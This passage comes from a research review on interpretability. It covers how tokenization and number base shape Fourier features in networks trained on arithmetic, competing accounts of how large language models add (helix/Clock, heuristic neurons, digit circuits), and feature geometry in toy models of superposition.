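*Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares encodings more directly by training a feed-forward network on addition modulo 113 with four kinds of input. The network grokked with one-hot vectors and with general-purpose text embeddings from OpenAI. With binary digits, test accuracy improved steadily, and with Fourier features the network fitted the training pairs and generalized at the same time. The delay in generalization on this task depends on whether the input already contains useful structure. Which structure is useful depends on the task, since binary digits removed the sharp transition for modular addition but not for modular multiplication.

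*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) shows a similar dependence in models trained on one arithmetic task at a time. On a scale where 1 is best, a Fourier encoding scored 0.85 for addition but 0.33 for multiplication and 0.24 for division. An encoding built from binary digits scored at least 0.98 on all three.

Fourier features can form even when the input encoding is fixed. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), transformers with frozen random embeddings still grokked elementary modular arithmetic, and the Fourier structure appeared in the output matrix, where an analysis of the embeddings alone would have missed it.

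Kam and colleagues also tested a middle ground between their restricted network and an ordinary one by passing a ReLU network's one-hot inputs through a linear bottleneck of d numbers. They trained it on modular addition for up to 50,000 steps. With d = 1 or 2, the network couldn't fit the training pairs. With d = 4 or 8, it memorized them but didn't generalize. From d = 16 it grokked, and the median delay fell from 15,000 steps at d = 16 to 7,250 at 32, 5,500 at 64 and 5,250 at 128. So even with one-hot inputs, a network with a narrow enough bottleneck fails outright, as the one with fixed circles did.

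### Splitting numbers into tokens

A language model's tokenizer determines how numbers are represented in its input and output. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits, while Qwen models use one token per digit. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) notes that Gemma 4 also splits numbers into digits. Researchers seldom report this choice. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers. Another 83 compared models that split numbers differently without mentioning the difference.

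The way numbers are encoded can determine whether Fourier features appear at all. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about 300 million parameters from scratch on ordinary addition, using tokens of up to three digits. They trained with AdamW and Muon, using two seeds for each optimizer.

When the numbers had up to nine digits, and so up to three tokens, Muon and AdamW produced the same representation. The embeddings of the number tokens had strong Fourier components at periods 2, 5 and 10, and a linear probe could read a number's remainder on division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly. When all sums were below 1,000, so that every number was a single token, the probes stayed near chance and the representation varied with the optimizer and the seed. Muon produced peaks at unrelated frequencies. With AdamW, the network grokked with one seed and never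 generalized with the other.

Fu and colleagues explain the difference by what each output token requires. Take 123,456 + 900,700, with each number split into two tokens. The last tokens add up to 456 + 700 = 1,156, so the model has to write 156 and carry 1. The next ones give 123 + 900 + 1 = 1,024, so it writes 024 and carries 1 again. Each output token is therefore a sum that wraps around at 1,000:

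cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + carry) mod 1000

Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 fit this task because all three numbers divide 1,000. The models also used the same matrix to read and write tokens, so the demands on the output directly shaped the number embeddings. When every sum is below 1,000, nothing wraps around, and the training examples would be identical if sums wrapped at 1,111 instead. Those examples therefore favor no particular period.

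The two experiments also differed in the amount of data. There are only about 500,000 pairs with a sum below 1,000, and each appeared about 1,000 times in training. Fu and colleagues therefore trained models on the same six-digit addition task with two tokenizers. The model with three-digit tokens learned the periods 2, 5 and 10, and the model with six-digit tokens learned neither the periods nor the remainders. This supports their explanation, although each token also appears much less often in training when most six-digit numbers have their own token.

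*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), an earlier paper, supports the same conclusion. It reports that a GPT-2-XL model trained from scratch on addition developed no Fourier features. GPT-2 has single tokens for most numbers below 1,000. The smaller GPT-2 reached 100 percent accuracy on addition when it started with number embeddings from a pretrained model, and less than 60 percent without them.

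### Changing the base

If wrapping at 1,000 produces the periods 2, 5 and 10, using another base should produce different ones. Fu and colleagues tested this with six-digit addition in three bases. In base 10, probes perfectly predicted remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 they did the same for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the Fourier peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance.

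The specific periods thus come from the numeral system. Fu and colleagues explain the base-16 result with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Addition modulo 10 splits into separate problems modulo 2 and modulo 5, and addition modulo 15 splits into problems modulo 3 and modulo 5. Addition modulo 16 can't be split this way because 16 is a power of a single prime. But the lack of a split can't be the whole reason for the failure in base 16, because addition modulo 113 can't be split either, and Nanda and colleagues still found clear Fourier features in their network for it. The experiment doesn't show what else was responsible.

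### Input tokens and output tokens

Changing a tokenizer usually changes both what a model reads and what it writes. Baeumel and colleagues separated the two in small four-layer transformers trained on three-digit addition. Each model read numbers either as whole tokens or as digits, and wrote them in either form, which gave four combinations. Models learned quickly and reliably when they wrote digits but not when they wrote whole numbers, largely regardless of how they read the inputs.

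Final accuracy supports this less clearly than the learning curves do. Baeumel and colleagues selected the five most accurate checkpoints of each type for closer study. Models that used digits throughout averaged 100 percent, and those that used whole numbers throughout averaged 85.3 percent. The two mixed types were almost equal, at 98.9 and 98.6 percent, so reading digits evidently helped too.

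The clearest evidence comes from probes at the "=" sign, just before the model writes its answer. These models wrote the units digit first so that they could handle carries in order. In models that wrote digits, linear probes could decode the units digit, but their accuracy for the tens and hundreds stayed near chance. In models that wrote whole numbers, probes could decode all three digits by the last layer. When Baeumel and colleagues reversed the order, the first digit could depend on a carry from the later ones. Probes could then partly decode those later digits in models that wrote digits. Accuracy for the second digit rose from 0.11 to 0.29 in models that also read digits and from 0.12 to 0.69 in models that read whole numbers.

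The units digit was harder to read with a linear probe in models that used whole numbers throughout. Baeumel and colleagues suggest lower accuracy and a nonlinear representation as reasons. Another possible reason, based on Fu and colleagues' account, is that nothing in this version of the task singles out the last decimal digit.

These experiments make the output format a strong candidate for what shapes a model's number representations, but nobody has isolated its effect in a production model. Such models use the same tokenizer for input and output, so researchers can't change one side alone without retraining. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also cites output format as a reason to expect different internal pathways in Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, than in models that must produce a multi-digit answer in a single pass.

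### Fourier spikes and usable structure

Periods 2, 5 and 10 also appear in models trained on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues found spikes at these periods in the number embeddings of every pretrained system they examined, including GPT-2, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer models, and older word embeddings such as GloVe. They also found the spikes in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. A likely reason is that people write round numbers more often than others. Since the spikes can appear without any arithmetic, a spike alone is weak evidence of an arithmetic mechanism.

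To find out which embeddings contain more than this, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a number's remainder on division by T. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A κ of 0 percent is chance and 100 percent is perfect. The models were similar in size and trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text. For T = 10, the transformer reached a κ of 85 percent, or about 87 percent accuracy. An LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, had a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer but stayed at chance.

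A one-dimensional example based on their proof shows how this can happen. Place each number from 0 to 999 on a line at the position

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

With A = 1 and B = 0.001, the numbers 7, 17 and 997 are at 7, 7.001 and 7.099. Numbers with the same last digit form a tight group, and nine cuts separate the ten groups. With A = 1 and B = 10, every number is at its own value. The last digits now repeat all along the line, and a linear classifier, which can make at most nine cuts, gets no more than 10.9 percent right. The spike at period 10 is equally large in both cases because it depends only on how far apart the averages of the ten groups are, not on how widely each group is spread.

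The LSTM had the second problem: its group averages were far apart, but the variation within the groups was much larger in the relevant directions. Fu and colleagues added residual connections like those in a transformer. With this one change, the LSTM reached κ = 39 for T = 10.

They cite Nanda and colleagues among the studies that inferred modular structure from Fourier spectra. The warning is fair for spectra alone, but Nanda and colleagues had also removed individual frequencies from their network's output and seen the loss rise. Removing a frequency whose spike merely reflected how often numbers occur would not have raised the loss.

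### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues next altered the training text of the 300-million-parameter transformer in several ways. The spikes remained in every case, but the probe scores for T = 10 changed a great deal.

| Change to the training text | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|
| None (context of 1,024 tokens) | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible to one another | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers visible to one another | 53.0 |
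| No number visible to any other | 45.0 |
| Context cut to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Context cut to 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context cut to 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with overall frequencies kept | About 0 |

The last row shows that number frequencies are enough to produce spikes but not readable remainders. Readable remainders depend on which words and other numbers appear near a number. A model still scored 45.0 when no number could interact with another, so no single source of information accounts for the full score.

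The optimizer mattered less, and its effect depended on the architecture. Muon gave a higher score than AdamW for the transformer (85.4 against 72.1) and for Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design (77.8 against 69.7). For Mamba-2, another recurrent design, AdamW did slightly better (80.1 against 76.7). The spikes and the probe scores both rose smoothly during training, unlike in grokking.

The remainders that were separable in 300-million-parameter models were also separable in eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, with κ above 98 for T = 2, 5 and 10. For remainders on division by 7, κ was near chance in seven of the eight, but DeepSeek-V3 reached 84.4 for T = 7 and 92.0 for T = 9. Neither 7 nor 9 divides a power of 10, so the decimal system doesn't explain these scores. DeepSeek-V3 differs from the other models in size, data and design,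 so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

All this evidence from pretrained models comes from probes, so it doesn't establish that the models use the remainders. Fu and colleagues did find that their unaltered model learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster than the model trained on randomly replaced numbers. However, replacing the numbers also removed everything else a model can learn about numbers from text.

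### Same task, different bases

Two studies of small transformers that read and write numbers digit by digit show that the base can matter a great deal for one task and much less for another. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained such transformers to find the largest number that divides two given numbers. A model got 13 of the divisors from 1 to 100 right in base 10, 27 in base 30, and only two in base 31.

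The models were relying on final digits. In base 10, the last digits of a number show whether it is divisible by 2, 4, 5 or 25, but not by 3. A base-10 model therefore answered 5 when the correct answer was 15. Model size made almost no difference. In base 30, accuracy was 93.3 percent with fewer than 300,000 parameters and 93.4 percent with 714 million. Some models with very large bases later grokked small primes such as 3. Training on more small numbers also helped, and raised the number of divisors the base-10 model got right from 13 to 48. The base strongly influenced what the models learned, but training data could offset part of its effect.

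In *Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025), the pattern of learning did stay the same when the number base changed. The task comes from the Collatz sequence. Given an odd number n, the model must predict the result of applying (3n + 1)/2 until the number is even, then halving until it is odd again. For example, 7 becomes 11, 17, 26 and then 13. Charton and Narayanan trained 56 models, one for each base from 2 to 57, and their accuracy ranged from 25 percent in base 3 to 99.7 percent in bases 24 and 32.

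Yet all the models learned the same groups of inputs in the same order, which depended on the task rather than the encoding. Each group consists of numbers with the same binary ending, which determines how many times each of the two steps has to run. The base-11 model, for instance, had mastered only numbers that end in 001 or 1011 in binary. These make up 37.5 percent of all odd numbers, and the model's accuracy was 37 percent. Models that used even bases learned more of the groups because even bases make binary endings easier to detect.

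Pretrained language models show similar evidence of stability. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes that place each decimal digit on its own circle. The probes recovered all the digits of a number with an accuracy of 0.91 in Llama 3 8B, which has tokens for whole three-digit numbers, and 0.92 in Mistral 7B, which has one token per digit. Circular base-10 digits are therefore not an artifact of splitting numbers into single-digit tokens. In Llama, they also tried to change one digit by 5 by flipping its position on the circle. The model produced exactly the intended number in only 10 to 15 percent of cases, compared with less than 1 percent for a similar linear edit. The circles have some causal role, but the model probably also carries the same information in other forms.

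The decimal periods can appear even in tasks with a different cycle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses periods such as 2, 5 and 10 to work out which month comes six months after August, although months repeat every 12.

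## Do large language models add numbers the way small networks do?

Pretrained language models represent numbers using features that repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but this doesn't tell us how they add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) makes the most direct claim that they add like toy networks. It concludes that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters, all use a form of the Clock, a method that represents two numbers as angles and adds the angles.

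Zhou and colleagues had already argued in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) that language models use waves to add numbers. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarizes their finding that MLP layers use slow waves to approximate the size of the answer and attention layers use fast waves for modular arithmetic. Their main evidence came from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on addition, and Kantamneni and Tegmark describe Zhou and colleagues' results for larger models as preliminary.

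### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the numbers from 0 to 360 through GPT-J and applied a Fourier transform to the activations after the first layer. The strongest fast waves had periods 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the main direction of variation was also close to a straight line. They combined the two patterns in one formula:

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

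Here h(a) is the activation at the token for a, C is a matrix fitted by regression, and the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle combined with a steadily rising coordinate forms a helix. In this formula, four circles share one rising coordinate.

The sum 37 + 45 shows how angles could produce an answer. On the circle with period 10, 37 is at 252 degrees and 45 is at 180 degrees. These add up to 432 degrees, which is the same position as 72 degrees and gives a last digit of 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 133.2 and 162 degrees, which add up to 295.2 degrees, the position of 82.

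Kantamneni and Tegmark based their choice of periods only partly on the data. They included 100 partly because our number system is decimal, and the peak at period 2 disappeared when they analyzed 361 numbers instead of 360. Their interventions are therefore better evidence than the spectrum.

For these, they used activation patching on sums with a and b from 0 to 99. They used the helix to approximate the activation at a in a problem a + b, then patched this approximation into a problem with a different first number. If the helix captures the information the model uses to add, the logit of the answer to a + b should rise. They averaged this rise over 100 pairs of problems the model could solve.

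The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J. "Full" means patching in the real activation. PCA uses the activation's nine main directions of variation, and the polynomial has nine terms.

| Task | Helix | PCA | Circles only | Polynomial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
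| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| a mod 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| x − a = 0, solve for x | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86 percent of the full effect and PCA 74 percent. The helix's circles did almost as well without its straight line, so the periodic part matters most. The helix did worse than PCA on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and the simple equation, which suggests these tasks depend on information the helix leaves out.

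Further checks support the result for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, and a helix fitted to 80 percent of the numbers still outperformed PCA on the rest. Removing the helix directions from a layer hurt addition performance about as much as removing the layer's whole activation at the token *a*.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also suggest why a model would use circles when it already has a line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations and added numbers by adding their positions along it. Although the fit was nearly perfect (R² = 0.997), this method gave the right sum less than 20 percent of the time for answers below 100, compared with more than 80 percent for GPT-J. Small errors in position can confuse neighboring numbers on a line, and fast waves keep those numbers apart.

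### What "using the Clock" can mean

In GPT-J, attention heads in roughly layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them, and later MLPs turn the result into logits. Of the 20 most important heads, 11 only move a and b, five pass on the finished sum, and four do some of both. At the last token, a helix for a + b fits the activations well. At some layers, this nine-term fit has more causal effect than 27 principal components. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as compelling evidence that GPT-J uses the Clock algorithm.

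But if a model stores numbers on a helix, it will store the answer on a helix however it obtained it. A model that had memorized 37 + 45 = 82 could pass the same test. The patching results show how the model represents the numbers and their sum, and that its output depends on this representation, but not which operation produces the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge this, saying they suspect the model uses trigonometric identities but could not isolate them.

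The toy network doesn't settle the matter either, because researchers dispute how much of the Clock's multiplication happens in it. The claim that language models "use the Clock" is well supported only if it means that they build sines and cosines of a + b from those of a and b, which a Pizza would also do. If it means that attention does the multiplying, GPT-J doesn't look like a Clock, since its MLPs do most of the combining.

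GPT-J's neurons could help narrow this down. Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled the input to each important neuron as a sum of separate waves in a, b and a + b, plus linear terms. When they patched in these modeled inputs, the model kept about 75 percent of the performance it had with the real ones. In layers 14 to 18, the waves in a and b dominate. In toy networks, equal phases for a and b produce the Pizza algorithm's disc, and independent phases produce a torus. Comparing the two phases in GPT-J's neurons would show which case it resembles. The torus seems more likely if separate heads write the two numbers in separate directions, but this is a guess.

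### Neurons that multiply

The helix for a + b fits the last token less well in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the cause is Llama's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two signals. Most toy studies of addition leave out gating, and it could matter a great deal because the Clock's identities require multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b.

Feucht and colleagues located the addition step at layer 18 and found 28 neurons there, about 0.2 percent of the layer's MLP, that write to the directions holding the sum. Setting these 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero left it at 86 percent.

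The neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the Fourier directions of its own period, and its neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points at the angle of the correct sum. This is the most direct evidence so far of how the model performs the addition itself. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number through the gate and the other through the second signal, and multiply the two. But in plain addition, all 28 respond to both numbers through both signals. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may already have partly combined the numbers by this point.

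One odd result fits the wave account well. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, Llama tended to answer 14 but sometimes answered 114. Waves with periods of 100 or less have the same values for both numbers. They propose that the model never represents the hundreds place for months, because the sums are always small.

The experiment also shows that Llama, unlike the toy networks, first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February in later layers, instead of adding modulo 12 in one step. It also failed at explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 and 24. Llama may share with the toy networks a way of adding with waves, but not their solution to modular addition. The waves don't fully control Llama's output either. To steer it toward a chosen sum, Feucht and colleagues had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal,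 and the results varied from prompt to prompt.

### A collection of rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They argue that these models combine many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than memorizing answers or following a single algorithm.

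They patched individual neurons to measure their effects and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for the middle and late MLPs to produce correct answers. They then compared each neuron's activations with rules such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". They counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped enough with the problems the rule covers. By this test, 91 percent of the most important neurons in Llama 3 8B followed at least one rule. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest.

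Nikankin and colleagues tested this by setting all the neurons for one rule to zero. On problems covered by that rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 percent, and for most rules it fell less on other problems. When they instead zeroed neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem, accuracy fell much more than when they zeroed the same number of neurons for irrelevant rules.

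These rules and the waves may often be two descriptions of the same neuron. If a neuron follows a wave of period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 3, it will match the rule "the result leaves remainder 3 when divided by 10". A neuron that follows a slower wave will seem to respond to a range of results. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but consider them only part of the mechanism. For example, a neuron that responds only to one narrow range of results does not follow a single wave.

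*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) later tested whether the same neurons work on problems in different forms. Three Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, were given the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code. A small set of neurons was important in all three forms. Llama 3 8B sometimes solved an addition in one form but failed in another. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 percent of these failures. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

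This shows that the shared neurons carry the answer, but not how the model computes it, because the copied activations come from a run that has already solved the problem. The neurons' roles were also less stable than the recovery rate suggests. Only 53.9 percent of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same rule labels in all three forms, though the labels overlapped considerably. For problems written in symbols, 79 percent of the labels described the result rather than the input numbers. Some of these neurons may therefore read out a sum that earlier neurons computed, as the later MLPs in GPT-J appear to do.

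### Digit by digit, or roughly and exactly

*Modular Arithmetic* proposes that separate groups of neurons compute the units, tens and hundreds. The researchers selected neurons whose activations distinguish between digit pairs in one position, such as 7 + 1 in the units. They replaced those neurons' activations with those from another problem. If the model is solving 347 + 231 = 578 and receives the units activations from 261 + 512 = 773, it should answer 573.

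In Llama 3 8B, the swap produced exactly the intended answer in 51 percent of additions for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 percent. In the smaller model, the intended answer gained more probability than any other combination of the two problems' digits. For the units and tens, however, it gained only about 40 percent of what the original answer lost, so the swap also disturbed the output in other ways. The groups in Llama 3 8B also contained about 60 percent of the MLP neurons per layer, far more than the 1.5 percent that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

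Anthropic researchers traced a different division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model of undisclosed size. When it adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the answer is around 92. A parallel path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. Waves with periods that divide 10 are enough for the last digit, and a slow wave or a line is enough for the estimate. This resembles the division between fast and slow waves that Zhou and colleagues described.

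However, the last-digit path may not add angles. According to a review of *Circuit Tracing*, some of the features Anthropic found act like a lookup table for endings such as 6 and 9. There are only 55 unordered pairs of last digits, so a model could easily learn each one separately and still store the result on a circle. This is hard to judge because the method in *Circuit Tracing* follows the steps in a replacement model, which substitutes a more interpretable component for the MLPs, the parts that probably do the adding.

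### Where the accounts conflict

The studies largely agree on where addition happens. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) blocked communication between tokens in most layers of Llama-3-8B. When the last token could read from the others only in layers 15 and 16, the model kept 99.5 percent of its correct answers for sums of three numbers and 85.4 percent for sums of two. Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer from the last token with a linear probe from about layer 16 onward.

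The accounts also describe different levels, so all three can be true of one model. The wave account describes how a model stores numbers, the rule account describes when individual neurons respond, and the digit-circuit account describes which part of the answer a group of neurons affects. But the wave and digit-circuit accounts conflict over carrying. On a circle with period 100, 47 + 38 gives 85 without a separate carrying step, because the angles of the whole numbers are added. Independent digit circuits would give 75 unless something passed the carry from the units to the tens. *Modular Arithmetic* reports that the same mechanisms handle carries, but its main experiments use sums without carries, for which both accounts predict the same answers.

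When GPT-J gave a wrong sum, it was 10 too low in 45.7 percent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 percent. If the model were losing carries, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no such link. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, could decode carries almost perfectly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by layer 19, but the whole sum became decodable at about the same depth. A probe could therefore be detecting a carry that the model never computed as a separate step.

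Even the representation of numbers differs between large language models. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, found 22 directions in Gemma4-12B-it that control its answers to sums and differences. The 11 directions most closely aligned with Fourier features recovered only 23 percent of the full effect, compared with 84 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. This may be partly because Gemma 4 writes numbers one digit at a time, but the models differ in many other ways. The Gemma test was also done at layer 43 of 48, so Fourier features could matter more in earlier layers.

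Existing studies thus partly confirm that language models use Fourier features to add. Interventions support this in three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, but Fourier features account for little of the effect measured in Gemma. No study has confirmed the Clock's specific operation in a language model. Researchers have tested rules and digit circuits in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but almost always on short sums that the model answers without written reasoning.

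To test how a model adds, an experiment would have to change the inputs to the addition step rather than copy its result. In Llama, researchers could rotate the first number on its period-10 circle just before the two numbers combine, leaving everything else unchanged. If the model adds angles, the period-10 part of the sum should rotate by the same amount whatever the second number is, even if the rotation is a half step that matches no whole number. If the model uses separate rules for particular digits, the results would be uneven. To check for the Pizza algorithm, researchers could compare sums such as 21 + 36 and 21 + 31. Under that algorithm, the period-10 signal would vanish for 21 + 36, where the last digits differ by 5, and be strongest for 21 + 31, where they match.

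## Which assumptions produce the feature geometry seen in toy models of superposition?

Research on addition follows a few features that are easy to name in advance, such as the waves that represent a number. A language model also has to represent people, places, grammatical roles and probably far more features than its activations have dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to find out how a model can store these extra features. The networks did store them, and the features formed pentagons, triangles and other regular shapes. Researchers have since replaced most of the assumptions behind those networks, and the regular shapes have persisted less consistently than the extra features.

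### Five features in two dimensions

The network receives a list f of n feature values and has to reproduce it after squeezing it through m dimensions, where m is smaller than n. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list to a hidden vector Wf, and the same matrix, transposed, rebuilds it:

f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Column i of W is the direction wᵢ that represents feature i, and b contains one adjustable constant, or bias, per feature. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by feature importance.

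With five features and two dimensions, the geometry depended on how often the features were active. When they were always active, the network represented the two most important features in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, the network stored the four most important ones as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

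Neighboring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Non-neighboring directions are 144 degrees apart and have an overlap of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, then WᵀWf has a 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbors and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values but leaves the neighbors at 0.31 when they should be 0. A bias of −0.31 fixes this but cuts feature 1 to 0.69. To bring feature 1 back to 1, the network can make every direction 1.2 times as long and lower the bias to −0.45.

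| Active features | Output with no bias | Output with longer directions and a bias of −0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at full strength | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 at half strength | 0.5, 0.15, 0, 0, 0.15 | 0.28, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbors) | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbors) | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

The bias works perfectly only in the first case. It also weakens faint signals, which may be why the trained networks used only a small negative bias. In the last row, both active features vanish and the output contains only feature 2, which was inactive. The pentagon is therefore useful only if features are rarely active together. If each feature is active 10 percent of the time, two or more of the five are active in about 8 percent of inputs, and if each is active 50 percent of the time, this rises to 81 percent.

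A network without the ReLU never stored more than m features. Elhage and colleagues explain why with an approximate formula for its loss, in which Iᵢ is the importance of feature i:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second sum grows with every overlap, positive or negative, and this increase always cancels the gain from an extra feature. With a ReLU and one active feature at full strength, the penalty for an overlap becomes ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)². Negative overlaps then add no penalty, and a negative bias removes the penalty for small positive ones as well.

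### What the regular shapes depend on

This model assumes that features are rarely active and mostly independent of one another, that the network sees new random examples at every step, and that the output passes through a ReLU. To get the cleanest shapes, Elhage and colleagues also made all the features equally important and equally frequent. They then trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

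Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. In a pentagon of unit vectors, the denominator is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² = 2.5, so each feature gets 2/5 of a dimension. As Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity, the fractions clustered at 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. The researchers suspected that this structure was "at least partly idiosyncratic to the toy model".

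Small changes to the assumptions alter the shapes. Making one of the five features slightly rarer than the others distorts the pentagon. Once that feature is about 2.5 times rarer, the network stops representing it and arranges the other four as two opposite pairs. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, changed only how often the features were active. They found the pentagon's angles when features were active 25 percent of the time, but at 0.1 percent they found no clean geometry, only an upper limit on how much any two features overlapped. Most features of text are probably very rare, so this result counts against expecting polygons in language models.

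The geometry also depends on the architecture. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, derived the best way to share dimensions among features in a related toy model. The most important features get a dimension to themselves, less important ones share, and the least important get nothing. The architecture affected how common sharing was and the size of the groups of features that shared dimensions.

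Elhage and colleagues tested features that occur together. When the network had enough dimensions, it placed these features at right angles to each other. With fewer dimensions it placed them side by side, and when the features were frequently active it merged each pair into a single direction. It placed features that never occurred together opposite each other. These tests used only simple groups of artificial features, while words in real text are related in much more complex ways.

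### Features that occur together

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) began with 12 artificial features arranged like the months of the year. For each example, they picked a point in the year and switched each month on or off at random, with months near that point more likely to be on. They then trained Elhage and colleagues' network, and a version of it without the ReLU, on this data.

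The version without a ReLU always learned the data's main directions of variation, which are waves around the year, so with two dimensions the months formed a circle. The ReLU network did the same with fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it represented the months as pairs of opposite directions and used the ReLU to filter out the interference. Six dimensions are exactly enough for this because each pair needs one dimension and twelve months make six pairs. With twelve dimensions, each month got its own dimension and the circle disappeared.

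In the circle, interference helps the network. The value it rebuilds for feature i, before the bias and the ReLU, is

‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

The second term is the interference, which is noise in the pentagon. But if the features vary together so closely that m dimensions capture all their variation, the best linear solution makes the second term equal to (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ, which is exactly what the first term lacks. Suppose the 12 months' values, measured from their averages, always follow a single wave around the year. Two dimensions are then enough, and each month's direction has a squared length of only 1/6. If the wave peaks in December, December's own direction provides one sixth of its rebuilt value. November and January provide an eighth each, June provides another sixth because its value is low when December's is high, and the other months provide the rest.

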